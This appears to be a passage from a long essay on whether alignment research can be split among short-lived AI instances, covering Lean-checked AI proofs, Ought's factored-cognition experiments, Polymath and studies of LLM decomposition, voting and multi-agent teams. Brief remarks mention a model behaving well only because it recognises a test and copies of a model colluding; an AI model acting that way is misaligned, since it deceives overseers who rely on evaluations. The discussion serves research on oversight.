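Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, places tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, like winning at chess or making a program pass a fixed set of tests. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, and experts may disagree about whether someone did it well. Most research projects contain both. In the flattery example, counting how often a model gives in to a mistaken user is *outcome-gradable*, because a test fixed in advance can score the result. Deciding whether the model has become more truthful or merely more argumentative is fuzzier.

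In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" research by whether a precise measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. They judge "normal science" by whether an experiment was sound, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category, including the discovery that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned more generally. "Conceptual research" covers questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time people need an answer, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples are philosophy and the parts of alignment research that identify new dangers or assess plans nobody can test yet.

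Carlsmith asks whether people can judge automated research, which is a different question from whether short-lived instances can divide it. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. But relativity is also Soares's example of work that requires years of rebuilding ideas in sequence, so a theory can be easy to test and still be hard for many short-lived instances to find.

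Carlsmith hopes that AI systems able to do the testable kinds of research will help people automate the conceptual kind. These systems could run many experiments on ways of judging work that people can't judge unaided. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists who know little string theory to reproduce those results with the model's help. A way of questioning the model that works there might also work for arguments about alignment. Short-lived instances could divide up such experiments because each has a known right answer. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about the answers. So the hope depends partly on whether methods that work in string theory also work where there is no known answer to check against.

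One critic objected that ordinary science is full of conceptual judgement. The critic had looked up how long neurons take to reabsorb a chemical messenger after releasing it, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The critic attributed the difference to one experiment resting on a false assumption and measuring something else. Perhaps the chemical leaves the gap between the cells well before they reabsorb it.

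Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it, and that experiments could probably test this idea. The critic answered that people can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out, but if it reports none, they can't check whether it missed one. This is a serious problem for splitting research into small tasks. For example, a worker told to count how often a model deceives people may count accurately but miss that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

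### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example for this view, because a computer can check each piece of the work. People and AI systems write proofs in a programming language called Lean, using *lemmas*, which are smaller results that help to prove a larger one. Each lemma has a precise statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Anyone can then use the lemma by citing its name.

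Suppose one worker proves a lemma that the square of every even number is divisible by 4. A second worker, who wants to prove that the sum of two such squares is also divisible by 4, can cite the lemma twice without reading its proof. If the first worker had proved the lemma only for even numbers above 10, Lean would reject the second worker's proof until someone dealt with the smaller numbers. The second worker can also start before the first one finishes, because Lean lets people state a lemma, mark its proof as missing and build on it.

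Lean also checks the recombination, since the final theorem has to follow from the lemmas. If a coordinator had split logical induction into one task per property, Lean could have confirmed each partial result and would have rejected any invalid attempt to combine them. But the coordinator couldn't have learned from Lean which lemmas to ask for instead.

### How AI systems found the proofs of autumn 2026

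On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had checked the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the run lasted 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, their combined working time was about a century. These figures don't show whether the agents shared lemmas or each tried to prove the whole theorem.

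A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture states that when many constraints must hold at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this as 1 to 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They conclude that the typical result can't have needed 10,000 agents.

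OpenAI did not say in its announcement how the model found the Unique Games proof. It may have come from a single agent, like most of the others, but there were exceptions, such as a major result about the Riemann zeta function that OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure.

Anthropic disclosed a little more about its algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem. Its paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The provenance statement doesn't give the number of agents, sessions or attempts. The token total is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's results, so the search was probably much smaller than the one for Navier–Stokes. But one long run, a relay of shorter ones or dozens of parallel attempts could each have produced 14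 million tokens.

A single prompt can also start many agents. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes an earlier proof for which OpenAI prompted the model to delegate tasks to as many as 64 agents.

The best-documented pattern is therefore one agent working on a whole problem. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which is more like running whole projects in parallel than splitting one project into small tasks. The results are good evidence that fairly short runs can produce original research, but little evidence about workers who each see only one lemma.

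Some of the projects did use one another's results. Leech and colleagues note that a 62-page paper about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the release, and that four papers cite the zeta function result. These projects passed each other finished theorems, the kind of result that Lean makes safe to share. However, only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

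### Splitting the checking and splitting the discovery

As with logical induction, checking is easier to split than discovery. A computer can check lemmas one at a time without information about how they were found. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported on 7 October that the Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, asked an AI model about the basic properties of one component, and the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. Lean could check the lemmas in each section separately, but a person given only one section could hardly have answered her question.

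Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Another way to divide the checking is to separate the statement from the proof, as Szeider did in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, where he checked the statement of OpenAI's Lean proof without judging the proof itself. He found the statement correct, but it gave a weaker limit on the running time than the paper did. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

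According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), instances of the same models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean's kernel checks the proof's logic no matter who wrote it, but copies of one model could all misread the theorem in the same way.

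Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because the hypothesis concerns how the running time grows as problems get larger without limit. But a result can pass a test without being useful. If an alignment project is judged only by whether it lowers a deception score, it might produce a method that lowers the score but makes no difference in practice.

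A good test still helps with discovery, because it makes failed attempts easy to discard. OpenAI's model produced no published result on about nine in ten of the problems, and those failures did little harm. If a lab made 4,000 attempts at a fuzzy alignment problem, it might get thousands of plausible papers and have to read them all to find the good ones.

### Who chooses the problem

Mathematicians had posed the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis long before AI systems settled them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI agent chooses more of the research direction itself. The researchers asked an agent built on Meta's Muse Spark model to create benchmarks (sets of tasks) that measure how well other AI agents do research. The agent made ten tasks, saw how well two models did on them, and revised the benchmark over ten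 rounds.

A good benchmark should be hard, but the agent could also produce low scores by making the tasks impossible. The researchers therefore had an AI judge check, among other things, whether the tasks in each version were feasible and measured what they were supposed to. The judge found that the supporting files in one version gave away the answers.

When the agent chose its own subject, Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. The researchers then asked the agent for tasks about whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. With a one-sentence brief, Muse Spark's score fell only to 84.4. When a person wrote detailed instructions and picked the source material, it fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98, 83.1 and 65.9 respectively. Detailed instructions added less difficulty to a benchmark about avoiding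 dead-end research ideas, where they lowered Opus 5's score from 90.7 to 84.4.

Li and colleagues conclude that people are still crucial when ideas are formed. Their evidence is limited to benchmark creation, and the fully autonomous result comes from one run on a subject the agent chose. The detailed instructions came with selected sources, so it's also unclear how much the instructions alone helped. A third benchmark allowed a cleaner comparison. After the agent had worked for five rounds without further human feedback, the researchers continued the project in two versions, only one with human guidance. The guided version ended up better. Li and colleagues expect these results to change as models improve.

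For now, the difference between one sentence and a detailed brief suggests that an agent needs a lot of context when a score can't fully define success. Someone who understands the project can write that context down for a short-lived worker, but then that person has already done part of the research.

### Predictions for alignment research

If success depends on whether results can be scored, the quality of the test should matter more than the size of the task. Short-lived instances might divide a 200-page proof successfully but struggle with a two-page argument about which dangers to look for. They should do well in trials like Anthropic's, where agents try to improve a measured score, and badly at overall safety assessments, which no test can score as a whole. A better test should often help a team more than additional instances would. Failures should usually occur because a result passed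 its test without doing what people wanted.

The view would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if workers with an excellent test still failed because each saw too little. It would also be less plausible if teams did well on fuzzy tasks with no test. One could examine the first possibility by giving the same unproved theorem to a single agent with full context and to a team whose members each see one lemma. Both would get the same number of tokens, and Lean would check their proofs. The team's total would have to include the tokens spent choosing the lemmas, since most of the discovery may happen at that stage.

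## Experiments with people who each saw a small part

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments on how much capable people can do when each sees only a small part of a task. It chose tasks with answers it could check, which avoided the main difficulty of fuzzy research. So if splitting still went badly, the likely reason was that people had too little time or information.

### A relay of ten-minute turns

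In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that its puzzles would take a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Ten minutes later, a player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Every player could read the original puzzle, so the work was not strictly split, but the time limit pushed players toward splitting it. Someone who needs most of ten minutes to understand a puzzle can contribute only by doing a self-contained subtask that an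 earlier player set out.

The players worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players. They had to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, so the program would treat 9876543210 as if it had no 9. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the chain ended after almost seven hours of work. Testing the program on that number could have exposed the fault. But to think of the test, a player had to understand both the puzzle and how the code kept its record, and Ought thought this was difficult to do in ten minutes with a program of that size.

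One step in a different puzzle, about prime numbers, suited the format much better. The players needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and one participant recalled that someone could write this test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. On some other turns, the same participant had opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it.

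Some chains did build on earlier work. Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns, each continuing from the one before. Another chain of 13 attempts came within about a hundred-millionth of the right answer, though it still counted as unsolved. But a participant told John Wentworth that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Shah had forecast something similar. A puzzle solved this way is poor evidence that the work can be split.

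The failures are also hard to interpret. As Ought (2018) acknowledged, some volunteers could not have solved these puzzles alone even with unlimited time. Most had little practice at the relay, and it usually took several attempts to learn that helping the next player mattered more than pushing ahead. The players were mostly strangers, so they couldn't be sure the code they inherited was free of bugs. Ought also had no control group of similar players solving the same puzzles alone, so nobody knows how much the relay slowed them down. The 40 puzzles received 48 hours of work in total, an average of 72 minutes or about seven turns each, and some would have taken one person longer than that.

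### What short turns cost

A simple model illustrates how much of the trouble the time limit could cause by itself. Suppose every session lasts T minutes. The worker spends r minutes reading the task and the notes, and w minutes writing notes for the next worker, which leaves T − r − w minutes for progress. The overhead, meaning the minutes of work needed for each minute of progress, is then

T / (T − r − w).

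Suppose reading takes six minutes and writing takes two. These figures are invented but plausible for a puzzle with a page or two of notes. A ten-minute session then leaves two minutes for progress, so the overhead (session length divided by time left for progress) is 5. It falls to about 1.36 with thirty-minute sessions and about 1.15 with hour-long ones. Eight-minute sessions leave no time for progress, so adding more workers doesn't help.

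With an overhead factor of 5, the 72 minutes spent on the average puzzle would have produced only about 14 minutes of progress, and even the quickest puzzles needed 20. On these assumptions, the relay would have failed on most of its puzzles even if the notes had conveyed everything.

Reading time also tends to grow as the notes get longer. If each ten-minute turn adds 15 seconds of reading for every later player, the first player makes two minutes of progress, the second makes one and three-quarters, and the ninth makes none. The first eight players have then worked for 80 minutes and made nine minutes of progress. Someone has to shorten the notes before the chain can continue, and one reader of the results suggested having one player in every few do only that. In this model, if a player gives up two minutes of progress to cut the reading time from six minutes to four, the next player makes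 up the loss.

The formula leaves out the loss that most worries the sceptics, the loss of understanding that a worker has built up but can't put into notes. Ought could have tested for this by running relays with turns of ten, thirty and sixty minutes alongside people working alone. If a relay of hour-long turns needed only about 15 per cent more time than one person, reading and writing notes would explain most of the extra time. If it needed three times as long, the notes would be missing something important. Without that comparison, the relay's poor record could be due to either the time spent on notes or the understanding they left out.

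### Questions split into trees

Ought's web app Mosaic came closer to strict splitting because it implemented Stuhlmüller's tree of separate workspaces. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

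A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Coordination took some of the extra time. Ought had expected that a person could decide who worked on what, but this was so difficult that Ought wrote scheduling software instead. Participants also had to agree on norms, such as whether to use all the time available for a subquestion or give some back.

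The 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the questions harder. Ought concluded that it should relax the time limit and instead restrict how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters each way. That experiment would be more useful for the proposal about AI instances, because it separates the effect of having little context from the effect of being in a hurry. At the end of 2018, Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It thought these participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question.

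In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up the work of producing an answer to having them split up the work of checking one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question needed an extremely large tree of smaller tasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read the review offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to fool the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who chose between two new answers under the same limits.

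These trees grew quickly too. If every judge asks six questions, three further levels add 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 judgements. One real tree ran for over two months without reaching a decision at the top, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

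Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies as they tried to win, but the good ones they found tended to exploit the rules of the game or the peculiarities of album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time designing strategies, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. As the optimists point out, copies of a model could all share one such strategy, but Ought could not leave the design work to people who did it only now and then. A laboratory would have to repeat that work if the strategy failed on the next kind of problem.

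### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most carefully measured experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from short quotations, even if it was false, and another expert picked quotations to undermine the argument.

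Ought tested three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of quotations supporting it and up to 200 opposing it. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Some judges saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review or the rest of the argument, whereas the judge in human debate experiments usually sees the whole exchange. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

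| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1: the claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2: the claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the judges got useful information from the fragments. But at depth 2 they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

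Such errors are likely because every step must pass. Arguments at depth 2 averaged about four steps. If judges approve each sound step 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a sound four-step argument passes only 41 per cent of the time. That is close to the 10 in 24 that Ought observed, though the match may be a coincidence. A research project split into forty steps would need a less strict rule or much more reliable judges.

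The results in the table are also optimistic, because Ought chose how to score each depth after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the passing mark and the way of combining the judges' estimates that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. The judges disagreed so much that these choices greatly affected the results. When Ought instead required roughly three-quarters of the judges to rate every step above 50 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59 per cent.

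Using this second rule, Ought found 12 true claims that the judges had rejected. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to the error, so better preparation might have helped. In six cases, some of them among those eight, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, a reviewer can make it clear that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word, and no short quotation from the review would convey the same thing.

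Similar problems led judges to accept false claims. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, but the opposing expert had trouble fitting the scattered clues about their age into a short quotation. The judges' mistake was reasonable given what they could see, and they could not have learned about the graduate through more time or greater intelligence. In eight of the nine successful arguments for false claims, judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence.

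Ought found no clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, even though some depth-2 judges saw slightly more text. The optimists' case depends on splitting continuing to help as the tree grows, and testing two shallow depths can't show whether it does. Ought hoped that future trees of depth 5 would do better. Its employees also wrote the claims and arguments themselves, and picked claims that suited depth-2 arguments.

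Ought doesn't seem to have run the larger test. Wei Dai replied to Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) by asking whether these inconclusive results were the last. Ought's list of its work on factored cognition includes no later experiment with people, and the next item is its 2022 tutorial on language models. In Ought's 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, staff said their findings had "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". When an experiment failed, they found it hard to tell whether the cause was splitting the task or choosing an unsuitable one.

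### Mathematicians working in public

Large groups have solved research problems together, but often without limiting what each person sees. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether readers of his blog could solve a hard problem by posting comments, even one that didn't naturally split into many subtasks. He called this the Polymath Project. The group first looked for a more elementary proof of a theorem about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The theorem says that a player who marks enough squares can't avoid completing a line. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers announced a solution within six weeks. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work.

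Gowers thought the Polymath group moved quickly because an idea that looks promising to one expert may be an obvious dead end to another. This benefit depends on people seeing one another's unfinished reasoning, which strict splitting would hide. Anyone could read the whole discussion and return to it for weeks, so Polymath is good evidence for open collaboration but provides little evidence about workers with small contexts.

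Terence Tao, who took part, wanted to find problems that produce many simpler subproblems for people to work on in parallel, but someone had to check all the contributions by hand. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026) describes how he turned to Lean to remove this bottleneck. In November 2023 he invited volunteers to translate into Lean a proof he had just completed with three colleagues. He broke it into lemmas of about five lines and posted lists of unfinished ones for people to claim. The project took about three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code himself. The volunteers could work on small pieces partly because Tao already understood the whole proof and knew which pieces to ask for.

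Tao's next project split a question that nobody had yet answered into 22,028,942 smaller ones. The goal was to determine, for every pair of laws from a list of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first implies the second. For example, x + y = y + x doesn't imply (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), because an operation can satisfy the first law without satisfying the second. A volunteer could settle one pair without knowing anything about the others, and Lean could check the answer.

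Volunteers resolved more than 99 per cent of the questions within days, mostly by running short programs, but 238 remained after a month. By the end of March 2025 the group had been stuck on the last four for several weeks. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that perhaps two dozen of the negative answers each needed a delicate construction designed for that case alone. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean, written by several people. The group finished on 14 April 2025.

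This was an unusually favourable case, since Tao chose the problem because it would split well. Even so, a few questions remained that needed long, concentrated effort. A map of 22 million relationships is still useful with four gaps, but Wentworth's objection to splitting alignment research was that the few subproblems left over might be essential.

### Crowdsourcing with a fixed plan

Companies and researchers also split work among paid strangers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where tasks have to be simple because workers have unknown skills and little commitment. The person requesting the work usually decides in advance how to divide it. For an encyclopedia article, one worker might write an outline, others collect facts for each heading, and another turn the facts into prose.

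A system called Turkomatic let workers decide for themselves how to divide a task. According to the summary in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. Workers succeeded on a wider range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people, or when the requester could review and edit the plan during the work. Ought had reached a similar conclusion with Mosaic, where workers could carry out pieces of a task but were much worse at devising them.

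Having an expert write the plan in advance doesn't fully solve this. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that fixed workflows constrain complex work. If a worker collecting facts for an article discovers that its subject is really two people with the same name, the outline is wrong, but the worker may have no way to change it. Research often produces surprises like this.

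### From human workers to AI workers

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers and applies crowdsourcing methods to sequences of language-model calls. For example, a designer who wants varied answers can give the same job to several workers.

But not all of the human results apply to AI instances. Models read so fast that their context window is more likely to limit them than time is, and the same formula works if T, r and w count tokens instead of minutes. Suppose an instance has room for 200,000 tokens, reads 20,000 tokens of notes and reserves 5,000 for writing its own. Its overhead is about 1.14, roughly that of a person with an hour-long turn. An instance could therefore do well in a relay where people with ten minutes did badly. Overhead would be high again if a laboratory gave each instance a very small context.

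Identical copies with a tested procedure would also avoid two problems Ought saw in the relay, uneven skill and lack of practice. A tree that took 22 people two months might take AI instances a few minutes. But Ought relied on several judges per step to catch individual mistakes, which works less well when the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

The problem of missing evidence applies most directly to AI instances. An AI judge that sees only the words "kids" and "brats" lacks the same evidence as a human judge, because the college graduate is mentioned elsewhere in the review. A more capable model might be more suspicious of the quotations and ask for more text, but that helps only if it is allowed to see it. The 41-player chain suggests a similar risk. An instance can read inherited code far faster than those players could, but if it sees one function and not the puzzle, it may be unable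 to tell that the function does the wrong thing.

Current models have probably seen the solutions to the relay's puzzles in training, so rerunning it with the same puzzles would not settle the question. A fair test would need new problems, and would compare instances working from notes or single pieces with instances that see the whole problem. Ought's experiments had no group that saw the whole problem, so they showed that people with little context struggled, but not how much of the difficulty came from the missing context.

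## Language models working in fresh contexts and in teams

Researchers can give a language model the same question twice, once in a single context and once split across several, and see which works better. Ought's experiments with people lacked this comparison. The earliest tests used small problems with known answers, such as the arithmetic tried by EleutherAI, an open research group. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how people traced a model's wrong answers about scientific papers to the step that had failed, then rewrote that step or split it further. On questions about the placebo in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent. These people could see the whole procedure, so the result is weak evidence about workers who each see only one step.

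An experiment at Anthropic in 2023 came closer to measuring how much accuracy a model loses by working in fresh contexts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. When the model reasoned step by step in one context, it got 86.0 per cent right. When it wrote subquestions (how big is a Great Dane, how big is a pouch) and answered them in the same context, it got 85.6 per cent. When fresh contexts answered the subquestions without seeing the original question, it got 81.8 per cent. Dividing the questions therefore barely changed accuracy, but withholding context lowered it by about four points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that couldn't be answered without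 more context, then repeated them without fixing them.

Withholding context helped when the context was misleading. The researchers added a remark from the user favouring a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the model reasoned in one context, but by only 9 points when it answered the subquestions in fresh contexts, because those contexts left out the remark. The split version now did better, getting 72.6 per cent right against 64.7. Its written reasoning also seemed more *faithful*, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the final answer 34 per cent of the time with fresh contexts and 10 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This matters because overseers gain little from reading an instance's reasoning if it had no effect on the result. The experiment used one model, now very old, and questions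 that take a few steps.

### How errors build up and how voting removes them

Research takes many more steps, so it has more chances to go wrong. If every step must be right, and each fails independently with probability p, a project of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a project of a hundred steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of five hundred steps less than 1 per cent.

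Suppose three instances try each step and the majority decides. A step then fails only if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03 per cent. All hundred steps then succeed about 97 per cent of the time, at three times the cost. Three attempts at the whole task would cost the same but help much less. Each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of being right, so at least two are right only about 30 per cent of the time. This is an argument for small subtasks, because they let people or software catch errors before later steps depend on them.

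The calculation assumes that the instances make different mistakes. If every instance shares a tenth of the errors, the success rate falls from 97 to about 88 per cent, and adding more voters cannot raise it much above 90.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with a language model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. Earlier tests had found that models working alone rarely got past five or six discs. In this study, each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call for each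 move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, completed the twenty-disc puzzle without an error.

A lead of three votes is enough if one answer in a thousand is wrong, even in the worst case, where all wrong answers to a step agree. In that case, the wrong answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that a single answer is wrong and k is the required lead. Over a million steps, a lead of two gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows very slowly with the number of steps, so a lead of five would be enough for a trillion steps.

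The errors weren't completely independent. In a trial on 10,000 sampled positions, two runs of the model never failed on the same position. But in the full puzzle, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially before the software discarded suspicious answers. One step took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle differs from research in several ways. The model received the strategy in advance, so it didn't have to work out the steps. The position of the discs is all the next worker needs to know, whereas a description of a half-finished investigation usually leaves out something that matters. Each step also has one right answer in a fixed format, so software can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. That method wouldn't work for proposals for a test of deception, since two could be equally good and share no sentence. Meyerson and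 colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight, and that some important problems may have no suitable decomposition, or none that anyone can find. They have started to let models propose and vote on the decomposition itself, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

They also make the safety argument for splitting, and add that separate instances have less opportunity to collude. Their results support splitting work when someone has already planned every step. Most alignment research would need a great deal of planning before it met that condition.

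### Tasks that run in parallel and tasks that run in sequence

The most systematic comparison of single agents with teams, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of work. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, and compared one agent with four kinds of team on each set. In *independent* teams, the agents worked alone and software joined their answers. In *centralised* teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated one another. *Hybrid* teams had a coordinator and some discussion among the agents. Each team had roughly the same computing budget as the single agent.

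The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 81 per cent. One agent could read company filings while others looked at the news and at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team divided these three steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was close to zero.

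This fits Soares's distinction between parallel and sequential work, but on a tiny scale. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, so three agents sharing them equally would have about 1,600 each, or two to three pages of text. The handover problems that hurt people with ten-minute turns are bound to be severe under such a limit. Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is less certain, because the statistical effect behind it weakened when they accounted for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

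Splitting work looks better with much larger token budgets. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are very hard to find on the web. A main agent could search by itself or write briefs for subagents, which worked in separate contexts and returned reports. Each brief contained a limited objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still to satisfy. The system used several hundred thousand tokens per question. The researchers ran each model with and without subagents under the same budget.

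| Model | Correct without subagents | Correct with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash after training in delegation | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The three larger models gained six to nine points. The smaller Ling model gained nothing until the researchers trained it, which suggests that models can learn to delegate. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because the subtasks were self-contained and the workers saw little else. But the main agent kept the whole question in view throughout and could change its plan after every report. No instance could do that for long in a laboratory that used only short-lived instances.

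The training also bears on Wentworth's worry about credit assignment. When Wu and colleagues rewarded every subagent whenever the team got the right answer, accuracy fell from 72.5 to 71.0 per cent. This scheme sometimes penalised good reports when the team failed and rewarded misleading ones when it succeeded. When a separate model judged each report and blocked rewards for harmful ones and penalties for helpful ones, accuracy rose to 73.5 per cent. These differences are small, but they suggest that credit assignment is a problem even among copies of one model, where office politics plays no part. The judge also had the correct answer to each question, which nobody has for an open research problem.

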